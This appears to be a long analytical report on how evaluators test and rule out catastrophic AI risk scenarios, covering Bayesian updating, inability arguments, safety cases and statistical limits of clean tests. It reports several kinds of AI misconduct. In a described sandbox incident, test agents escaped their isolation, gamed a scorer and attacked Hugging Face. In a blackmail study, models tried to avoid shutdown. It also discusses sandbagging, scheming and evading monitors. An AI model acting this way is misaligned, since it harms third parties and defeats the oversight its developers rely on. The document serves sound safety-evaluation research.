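In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and changed an auxiliary assumption, the number of planets, then worked out where another planet would have to be. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Astronomers later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found Vulcan, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

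Both proposals were legitimate when astronomers made them, because astronomers knew where to look for each planet. Adding that Vulcan was invisible would have been illegitimate. Duhem left such decisions to the "good sense" of physicists, but the two cases suggest a more definite rule. A change to an auxiliary assumption is fair if people can test it independently of the result it explains away, and if they drop it if it fails the test.

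When a test finds no sign of danger, people most often defend an AI risk scenario by saying that the model hid its abilities or goals. This may well be true, and testers can investigate it, for instance by reading the model's written reasoning or by training it briefly on the task to see whether its score jumps. If a serious search finds nothing, the explanation is much weaker. Anyone who then says that the model must have hidden the evidence of this too has made the explanation impossible to test.

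METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR says it could become more concerned, since they might have learned to evade detection. METR has reasons for this view, although it can look like a way to explain away a clean result. In one of the incidents OpenAI reported, a model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that checking for evasion would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, so the idea is testable in principle, but not by the usual tests before release. Until someone gets that access, we can't tell from a clean result whether a model is behaving well or evading detection.

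Developers also rescue safety claims this way, and the same standard should apply to them. "It only happened because the safeguards were off" is a fair defence if somebody then repeats the test with the safeguards on.

### Putting numbers on it

Most observations neither refute a scenario class nor leave it untouched. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. If P(C) is the probability of the class before observation O, its probability afterwards is

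P(C | O) = P(O | C)P(C) / [P(O | C)P(C) + P(O | not-C)P(not-C)]

Suppose someone gives the class a 10% chance of being true, and would expect a benign test result 95% of the time if it were false. How much a benign result should change the 10% estimate depends on how often they would expect one if the class were true.

| Chance of a benign result if the class is true | Probability of the class after a benign result |
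|---|---|
| 95% | 10% |
| 80% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 0.12% |
| 0% | 0% |

With the 80% figure, for example, the calculation is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.855), or about 0.086. The result was benign in every row, so we can learn very little from a clean test until we know how likely one would be if the danger were real.

The bottom row is refutation in the strict sense. If the class forbids the result, its probability falls to zero whether it started at 10% or anywhere else. But that requires certainty about the auxiliary assumptions. Suppose the class forbids a benign result only if the testers got the model's best performance, and there is a 10% chance that they didn't, in which case the result would be benign anyway. A benign result then lowers the probability of the class from 10% to about 1.2%, so it is strong evidence against the class but doesn't refute it.

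The same arithmetic shows that refuting one member of a class can do little to refute the class. Assume that the three blackout scenarios split the 10% equally and that at most one of them is true. Suppose an observation refutes the rogue-system scenario but is just as likely under each of the other two as it would be if the class were false. The probability of the class then falls from 10% to about 6.9%. The misuse and many-agents scenarios each rise from 3.3% to 3.4%, because some of the rogue-system scenario's probability shifts to them.

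Bayes' theorem also requires the probability before a test to equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the 80% case, an alarming result would raise the probability of the class from 10% to about 31%, which balances the small drop after a benign one. So it is inconsistent to become more worried whatever the result. METR's view of GPT-5.6 Sol meets this requirement because METR treats open misbehaviour that gets caught as reassuring and its absence as a possible cause for concern.

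Popper would have rejected this use of probabilities. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, he calls the difficulties of inductive logic insurmountable, even if induction is only meant to make a conclusion probable. His scepticism is partly justified for catastrophic AI, because there are no past AI-caused blackouts to work from and the 80% and the 1% are therefore guesses. But without probabilities, we couldn't distinguish a result that the scenario makes very unlikely from one that it makes almost certain, since neither refutes it. The numbers are useful mainly because people who give them have to state which kind of result they think they have.

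### The agents that were supposed to be alone

A discrepant observation is one that conflicts with what a scenario or a safety claim implies. Safety claims are often universal, so a single counterexample can refute them. In July 2026, OpenAI found that one such case disproved an assumption behind its own tests.

OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several models, mainly an internal research prototype it did not intend to release. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that these tests run in a "sandbox", an environment meant to be separate from the public internet and the company's other systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately.

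METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and compromised parts of its systems.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they tried to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They could already produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had got them. According to METR, most of them seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

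The incident refuted the assumption that agents in separate sandboxes stay isolated from each other and from the outside world. One conclusion that rested on it was that no blackout could begin in a test environment, whether the attacker was one system or a thousand, because test agents couldn't reach outside systems. Many scenarios require that access, so its absence would have ruled them all out at once, but the incident showed that the agents had it.

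A hundred test runs are repeated measurements of what one agent can do only if the agents cannot pool their discoveries. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Results from agents working alone may therefore provide little evidence about the many-agents scenario.

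The first observation that contradicted the assumption of isolation came well before July. An agent left a note for other agents on 12 May, and later that month an internal team at OpenAI saw both message-board activity and forbidden internet access. In early July the company's security staff found a serious compromise, closed the routes they knew about and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. In effect, they kept the assumption of isolation and changed an auxiliary one, that these particular routes were closed. By the next day, agents had a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the earlier incident did not know about the first board or understand what the communication between agents meant. An observation can contradict an assumption for weeks without changing anyone's mind if it doesn't reach the people who rely on that assumption.

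OpenAI has since made the safeguards defence and tested it. It reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during these evaluations can drop more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for. The results support the claim that released models are much less likely to do this, but a hundredfold drop does not rule it out.

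### What the incident did not verify

The attack shows that large numbers of agents can coordinate without anyone telling them to, spend days on an aim their developer did not choose, and break into another company's systems. A real group of agents has therefore met, in some form, each of the three conditions in the blackout table.

But meeting these necessary conditions is not enough to cause a catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to cause a blackout. Their attack on a technology company's servers is weak evidence that they could disable a power grid and keep it off. The attack also slowed on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified. The incident does not show that such a group could keep running after people tried to shut it down.

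The attack doesn't verify the rogue-system scenario either, because that scenario needs one system with an unintended aim of its own, and many of these agents picked up their aims from each other. One hesitated to take an unauthorised action until another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part, and the group rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner for access because it would have been manipulative. This is some evidence that the agents had limits, but it is weak because most of them still joined the attack.

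METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances. METR could not query the research model that drove the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. These limits make the details about motives less certain than the basic facts of the attack, which OpenAI itself acknowledges.

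OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it shows that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. That claim is correct, and even cautious, because one had just happened. The incident neither confirms nor rules out the catastrophic scenarios, but nobody can now refute them by assuming that test agents stay inside the environments their developers put them in.

### Does an invented situation count?

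Testers can also deliberately create the circumstances for bad behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which models act against the organisation that deploys them. Its researchers gave leading models from several developers access to email at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the emails show that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Many of the models tried to blackmail him.

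Critics rightly called the set-up contrived, since the researchers had arranged the story so that the model had few other ways to avoid being shut down. How much this matters depends on which of the three claims the study is meant to support. It matters little for the claim that some model will choose a harmful act that nobody asked for, because real models made that choice, even though the executive was invented. One such case refutes the claim that no current model would ever do this.

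Because the scenario is contrived, the fact that a model resorts to blackmail in most runs is almost no evidence of how often it would do so in an ordinary office. A model that recognised the emails as fiction may also have been completing a plot. In that case, the study shows only that the model will write blackmail when the story seems to call for it. That is less alarming, but still a problem if the model ever mistakes a real situation for a story.

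The study doesn't verify a catastrophic scenario, because a threat to one executive is far less severe than millions of deaths. The opposite result wouldn't have refuted one either, because even if every model had declined to blackmail the executive, a different story might still have led one of them to do it.

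## How is a threat model turned into claims that a test can refute?

A test can refute a scenario only if some possible result would contradict it, and "a novice uses AI to black out a continent" is, on its own, compatible with almost any result. Evaluators first have to work out what the AI would need to be able to do, then find a task that any system with that ability would complete. An evaluation that uses such a task to show that a necessary condition of a threat model is absent is called a rule-out test. If the system fails the task, its developer can argue that it is safe because it lacks a capability the harm requires, which is known as an inability argument.

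### From a story to a test

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually turn a threat model into tests. Developers list the ways a model could cause harm, design "proxy tasks" to stand in for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and hold back or fix the model if it succeeds. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) adds a map of which capabilities depend on which others, but notes that evaluators usually leave this map implicit.

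A careful version of the procedure has six steps. Suppose the person who wants the blackout has no hacking skills.

1. Write the threat model as a chain of steps. The model breaks into a power company's office network, crosses into the separate network that controls the equipment, switches off enough substations to bring down the grid, and stops engineers from restoring power for weeks.
2. Find the necessary conditions. The person can't hack, so the model has to be able to cross between the networks by itself. If the person were an expert, this condition would not be necessary, because they could make the crossing for it.
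3. Choose a task to stand in for each condition. Testers can't attack a real power company, so they build a simulated pair of networks and ask the model to cross from one to the other.
4. Decide in advance which result would count as absence. It might be no crossings in fifty attempts of two days each.
5. Add a margin. Better tools or a slightly better model may arrive before the next test, so testers might raise the alarm if the model gets only halfway, for example by finding the machine that connects the two networks.
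6. State every assumption. Here the assumptions include that no route avoids the crossing, that the simulated crossing is no harder than a real one, and that the testers got the model's best performance.

If H is the harm, N is the capability and T is success at the task, the reasoning is

H ⇒ N ⇒ T, but not-T, so not-H

Both implications have to hold. The first fails if someone can cause the blackout without crossing between the networks. The second fails if the model could cross between a real pair of networks but not between the simulated pair.

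An easy task is better than a hard one for ruling out a danger. Testers who want to show that a model is dangerous should use a task at least as hard as the real attack, but those who want to show that it is harmless should use one that is no harder in any respect, because a model that can't do the easy version presumably can't do the real one. If the simulated networks are better defended than most power companies, fifty failures are poor evidence that most power companies are safe.

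Barnett and Thiergart also say that success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. They think testers might be able to justify this for misuse, because testers only need to understand the ways of doing the dangerous task as well as malicious people do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI acting on its own, which might find a way that no human would think of. But a malicious person can also ask the model to look for new ways, so the two cases differ less than this suggests.

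Occasionally a claim can be settled without a test. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that could not process audio because of how its developers had built and trained it. Few arguments about AI are this conclusive. Such arguments are harder to make for systems that act on their own, which may be able to gain access to tools they lack today.

### Can the model scheme?

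Balesni and colleagues worked out an inability argument for scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. A scheming model might deliberately do badly on a test of its hacking skills, or tamper with the data used to train its successor. They split the probability of disaster into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

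The scheming-inability argument is meant to show that the first factor, the probability that the model is able to scheme, is small. If that probability is 1%, the product of the three factors can't exceed 1%. Balesni and colleagues think any actual numbers would very likely be badly calibrated, so they use the formula to organise the arguments rather than to calculate a risk.

They propose to test a necessary condition called "scheming reasoning". A model with a goal and a strong incentive to scheme must be able to recognise that its overseers have opposing goals and can affect whether the model succeeds. It must then be able to work out that it should play along for now, evade or disable the oversight, or change the overseers' goals, and to act on that conclusion.

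They also distinguish models by how well they can hide this reasoning. Some can scheme only by writing out their plans in plain language, which a monitor could catch. Others could disguise them in their written reasoning, or reason entirely internally. So even if a model passes the test for visible scheming, a developer may still have a good argument, provided that someone is reading what the model writes.

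Some of the harms on their list don't require scheming reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that a malicious person could train a model to plant weaknesses in important software, even if the model could never have thought of the plan itself. They therefore require a further argument, for example that nobody has tampered with the training data, or that other safeguards would catch the bad code.

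The argument also requires that the map of capabilities is complete, that the tasks cover everything on it and resemble real use, and that the testers get close to the model's best performance. One way to support this last assumption is to show that the model is incapable of scheming and so isn't failing on purpose, but that reasoning is circular in a test of whether it can scheme. Balesni and colleagues conclude that many of the assumptions had not been confidently satisfied when they wrote.

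### Google DeepMind's tests

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing it in detail, with little input from the company, and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One was stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The other was basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its setting and being able to use them. DeepMind then argued that the model lacked at least one of the two:

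H ⇒ (S and A), but not-S or not-A, so not-H

This is logically valid, so any error has to be in the premises.

DeepMind used five tasks to test stealth. External reviewers found two of them most informative. In one, a model had to carry out a forbidden action and remove the traces. In the other, it had to word prohibited content so that an automated monitor would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. A third task tested strategic rule-breaking over a longer period, but a model might fail it just because it plans badly.

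The reviewers think the other two stealth tasks count weakly against DeepMind's claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. But the reviewers think this task measures persuasion more than stealth, so the result should be treated as weak evidence either way.

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks were versions of the same problem, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish its job without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Models did not reliably pass them, but a model with situational awareness could still fail because it gives up easily or uses its tools badly.

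The reviewers rated the evidence by asking how much more likely the failures would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They found moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on these particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. Their ratings for situational awareness were the same. They gave no numbers because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the tasks overlap. That decision seems right, and it means the tests fall well short of a refutation.

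In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi writes that Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro on its misalignment tests, including some impressive results, but judged Gemini 3.1 Pro too inconsistent to have reached the level of concern. Google gave few details. Inconsistency is reasonable evidence against some threat models but not others. A person misusing a model can usually try again after it fails, so occasional success may be enough. Balesni and colleagues point out that a scheming model will probably be caught if it tries to get round safeguards and fails, so it may not get a second chance.

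A different kind of test addresses the second factor in the formula, whether a model that can scheme will do so. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in as much as 8% when an automated auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour. Gemini 3 models also showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5. These results make it harder for Google to rely on the argument that its models wouldn't try to scheme, if they ever become capable enough for the inability argument to fail. They don't show that the models could scheme successfully.

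### Harm without stealth

The weakest premise in DeepMind's case is that an AI could cause severe harm only if it were as good at hiding as the very best humans. DeepMind based this on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and applied it to an AI under similar oversight.

That is a universal claim, so one counterexample refutes it. The external reviewers offer two. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike failure exceeded the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

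DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, and that its argument concerns deliberate, hidden sabotage. But CrowdStrike's faulty update got past the company's checks, so a saboteur who had written it on purpose would have had to hide only their motive. The case is strong evidence that sabotage doesn't require exceptional concealment, though it may require some.

Situational awareness has a similar problem. A model doesn't need to work out where it is and what it can reach if its operators put that information in its instructions or it can look up notes from earlier sessions. DeepMind mainly tested the model without the memory, tools and company documents it might have in real use.

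The reviewers also found routes that need neither ability. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent access to the settings of a live service. The agent makes a change that looks sensible, a colleague approves it, and under heavier traffic the new settings bring down Google Cloud for hospitals, airlines and payment companies. The agent has to be able to write and modify code, but it doesn't have to hide anything or even have an unintended aim.

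DeepMind can exclude this last scenario by narrowing its claim to harm through scheming, since an honest mistake isn't scheming. Its headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly discusses scheming. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves more of the danger for somebody else to deal with. It also doesn't answer the point about situational awareness, because a model that schemes with the help of information in its instructions is still scheming.

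The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that both abilities are absent, not just one. If the scenario requires both, showing that one is absent is enough to refute it. But if DeepMind is wrong that one of them is necessary, showing that the other is absent would still refute the scenario.

The reviewers held the case to the standard they would expect for deploying a system that could do severe harm. It isn't clear that DeepMind used the case for such a decision, and it may have been a research exercise. They praise it as unusually explicit, and DeepMind had already listed many of the weaknesses itself. Without that openness, outsiders could not have identified which premise to attack.

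### The cyber template and Zero Energy

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, proposes a similar argument about hacking. It breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Developers start from a set of risk models, derive proxy tasks from them, define the settings in which to run the tasks, and connect the results to the main claim.

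Applied to the blackout, the claims might look like this:

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The model can't help a novice black out the grid |
| Risk model | Any such attack requires the model to take over a well-defended network by itself |
| Proxy task | A model that could do that would be able to take over this simulated network |
| Setting | The model had the tools, time and access that it would have in a real attack |
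| Result | The model failed in every attempt |

A developer using AISI's Zero Energy network as the proxy task could have filled in the bottom row for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra.

This argument can no longer rule out the scenario for the two newer models, so the scenario is open again. Because the network had no human defenders, the developer might base a new inability argument on a later step, such as keeping control while engineers fight back. This is fair only if there are independent reasons to think the step is necessary and hard.

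Alternatively, the developer can switch to a control argument, but AISI's results can't show whether that would work, because the safeguards were off.

Zero Energy also shows why a margin is important. If testers record only whether a model takes over the whole network, their results can go from complete failure to complete success between one model and the next, with no warning. They can reduce this problem by scoring the intermediate steps. Balesni and colleagues mention that evaluators can break up a task that no current model completes and use the smaller steps to estimate how close a model is to completing it.

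### "We can't rule it out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included stronger security against theft of the model's weights and safeguards against its use to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give significant help with such weapons to people with only a basic technical background. That ability was the threshold for ASL-3, though Anthropic had not established that the model had reached it. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

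Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. This closely resembles modal falsificationism, the rule that a stated scenario counts as possible until someone refutes it. Under modal inductivism, Anthropic could have waited to treat the model this way until someone showed that it helped novices make weapons.

The resemblance is only partial, because Anthropic applied the rule to threat models it had already chosen, while modal falsificationism covers every scenario that anyone states. Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had ruled out the danger. When it couldn't, it added safeguards and still released the model. A company will find it much easier to admit that it can't rule something out when the admission doesn't stop the release.

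Google DeepMind has treated misalignment differently. In September 2025, it described its "instrumental reasoning" levels as warnings of when a model starts to think deceptively (Google DeepMind, 2025). But that month's version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* called these levels exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, so no test result had an agreed consequence. Google also treated Gemini 3.1 Pro's gains as too inconsistent to count. This in effect left the burden of proof with anyone who thinks the model has the ability, which is closer to modal inductivism.

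Rules across the industry are vaguer still. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most companies say they "may consider" significant actions such as pausing development. Who carries the burden of proof makes little practical difference if no result would oblige a company to act.

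### Was the threshold there before the result?

Testers who choose a threshold after seeing a model's score can always set it just above that score, even without meaning to be dishonest. For example, someone who already believed GPT-5.6 Sol was safe could easily have found good reasons to count cheating in the way that gave METR's lowest estimate. METR avoided this problem by having a usual rule for counting cheating and publishing the alternatives beside it.

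DeepMind set pass marks for its situational-awareness tasks, but the external reviewers object that the marks were arbitrary. For stealth, the threshold was "top human-level" performance. DeepMind reports that the human results were few and noisy, which limits how precise that threshold can be.

Google's judgement that Gemini 3.1 Pro was too inconsistent is hard to assess for the same reason. The judgement is worth much less if Google decided what consistency meant after seeing the results than if it set a rule beforehand, such as requiring a model to pass a given share of the tasks in nine attempts out of ten. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated April 2026, gives stealth and situational awareness a clearer place in the company's policy by listing a separate "tracked capability level" for them.

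Companies should be able to change their thresholds, because early ones may be badly chosen. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment unless companies publish what they changed and why.

### Who has to justify the assumptions?

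Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish every assumption behind their evaluations, along with a justification that outside experts would check. In their view, if a developer can't justify the assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests. They would stop development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions very probably hold.

This places a much heavier burden on developers than Anthropic's rule did, because they would have to refute the dangerous scenario and also defend each premise they used to do so. By Barnett and Thiergart's account, nobody currently knows how to justify the main assumptions for AI systems acting autonomously. Their rule would therefore stop work on any high-risk system for which autonomous action is a relevant danger, even if it did well in the tests. They might well accept this, but the tests would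 then have little effect on whether development continues.

One of several responses from people who write safety cases is to claim less. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an inability argument built on "red lines", or capabilities that a system must not have, but explicitly makes no claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound. This is honest, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to release a model.

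Balesni and colleagues suggest combining several arguments. A developer might argue that its model probably can't scheme, that it couldn't do much damage if it did, and that safeguards would probably catch it. This is better than relying on one argument, as long as the arguments don't share a weakness. But these three all depend on tests that bring out the model's best performance, so a model that hid its abilities could undermine all of them.

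A third reply is that some assumptions matter more than others. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that every safety case contains simplifications that are not literally true, so the question is whether they are "true enough" for the decision. The paper proposes that decision-makers list what they don't understand and check whether the decision depends on each item. If it does, they must resolve that item, explain why they trust someone else's understanding of it, or treat it as a reason not to decide.

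For the blackout test, it probably doesn't matter if the simulated company has the wrong number of printers, but it matters a great deal if the simulation leaves out an old remote-access system that many real power companies still use. Barnett and Thiergart's list would include both assumptions, and this method would help a decision-maker see which one deserves the effort.

The method relies on people recognising which gaps matter, and they may be wrong. Barrett and colleagues know this, and they suggest asking whether a safety case that seems coherent leaves out inconvenient facts, works only because someone has drawn the boundary of the system too narrowly, or accommodates anomalies too easily. When they tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, it led them to change the system and the argument as well as the paperwork. But they had not yet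 tested whether their questions can reveal how well a real decision-maker understands a case.

The external reviewers of DeepMind's case make the simpler demand that a safety case explain what behaviour would make it invalid. Safety engineers in other industries already treat these documents as provisional. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to maintain one from the start of a system's development to its decommissioning. For the blackout scenario, a developer could write that its case lapses the first time any of its models crosses between the simulated networks, and name the person who must then withdraw the case.

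## How much does a clean test result exclude?

A test result is clean when testers look for something dangerous and don't find it. In the blackout test, the developer's argument rests on fifty clean attempts, in which the model never crosses between the two simulated networks. These attempts limit how often the model would succeed in further attempts of the same kind, but they don't show that it can never cross.

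### The rule of three

If the model succeeds in a fraction p of attempts, and no attempt affects another, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean result very surprising. The conventional cut-off is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. The 95% means that a model with a higher rate would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty, not that the model has a 95% chance of being safe.

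The same calculation works for any harmful outcome, such as a chatbot giving instructions for a weapon.

| Clean trials | Highest rate left open | Harmful outcomes in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% (one in ten million) | 0.1 |

At a rate of 5.8%, an attacker who tried a dozen times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Small rates also matter when use is heavy. If people send a chatbot a billion requests a day, a rate of one in ten million means 100 harmful outcomes a day. To show that the expected number of harmful outcomes is below one, a developer would need about three times as many clean trials as there will be uses.

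These rates are upper limits. The true rate may be zero, but a clean test can't distinguish zero from a rate well below the limit. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how often a model would get a clean result on a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would get a clean result in only 0.5% of tests. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would get one in 59% of tests, and at 0.01%, in 95%.

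These figures are the inputs to Bayes' theorem, and they support Kaur's view that benchmarks are good evidence about common harms and very poor evidence about rare ones. Kaur works for a security company that might benefit from doubts about benchmarks, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

### What the rule takes for granted

The trials have to be independent. People who write benchmarks often reword the same request many times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If 1,000 prompts are made up of groups of 25 reworded versions, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 294 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur counts a hundred prompts as a single trial when an expert adapts each one to the model's last answer.

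Developers often don't publish enough for readers to check this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that developers reported. One Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, so neither the challenges nor the attempts can simply be counted as independent trials. A 0% reported without a denominator may not even mean zero events, since 0.4% also rounds to 0%.

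The trials also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This may not be a fault, because the benchmarks imitate attackers, who make unusual requests. But there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. If a model fails only on a kind of request that the testers left out, running more of the same trials won't reveal the failure. Attackers also look for the prompts that work best, so a model's average performance on typical prompts is a poor guide to how it will respond to them.

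OpenAI has tried to make its trials more realistic by simulating deployment with prompts like those real users send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests how well this forecasts misbehaviour after launch, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions before seeing the outcomes, which is a good safeguard against fitting the forecast to the results. The sample leaves out conversations with file attachments and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data. Even 1.3 million clean, independent conversations would not rule out a misbehaviour rate of about 2.3 in a million.

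Finally, testers have to recognise harmful outcomes. If an automated grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. This is a serious problem for sabotage, where a model that plants a subtle weakness in a program succeeds exactly when the grader misses it.

### A million years of flight tests

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical aircraft systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

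They then ask what someone should believe after running a program for t₀ hours without a failure. Starting from no particular view about its reliability, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. So after 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance that the program will fail within the next 1,000. Showing that it has an even chance of lasting a billion hours would take a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years.

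People can reach the conclusion sooner if they already have good reason to trust the program. But in one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a million must already more or less believe in the million, so the test adds very little. A good track record doesn't help much either. If a developer's method has worked in all n projects so far, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which is far too low for an aircraft.

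Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA, also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers usually can't know in advance that a new program will be this reliable. But they mention American telephone switches that had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, and neither paper claims that such reliable software can't exist.

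AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a model at once and a chat prompt takes only seconds. A large company may be able to afford thirty million short prompts. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours, and thirty million runs of that length would take about 53,000 years, or five years with 10,000 copies running at once. The most worrying scenarios involve long tasks, so brute-force testing is least practical for them.

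### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Testers who can't run enough trials may be able to learn more from each one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the fact that a model that refuses a request may still comply once in ten thousand tries. They call the chance of compliance the query's elicitation probability. It measures how close each query comes to causing a failure, even if no failure occurs in the test.

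The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They take the ten highest scores in the test and compare each one with S, the fraction of queries that score higher than it. For many kinds of behaviour, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line to S = 1/n gives a forecast for the worst query among n. For example, one can try to predict the worst of 100,000 queries from 1,000 test queries.

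They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful sentence. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error. In a separate comparison that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

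That is impressive for predicting something absent from the test, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. The deployments in the study were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests, drew queries from the same source, and had no attackers who learned from earlier failures.

The method did worse in a later test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

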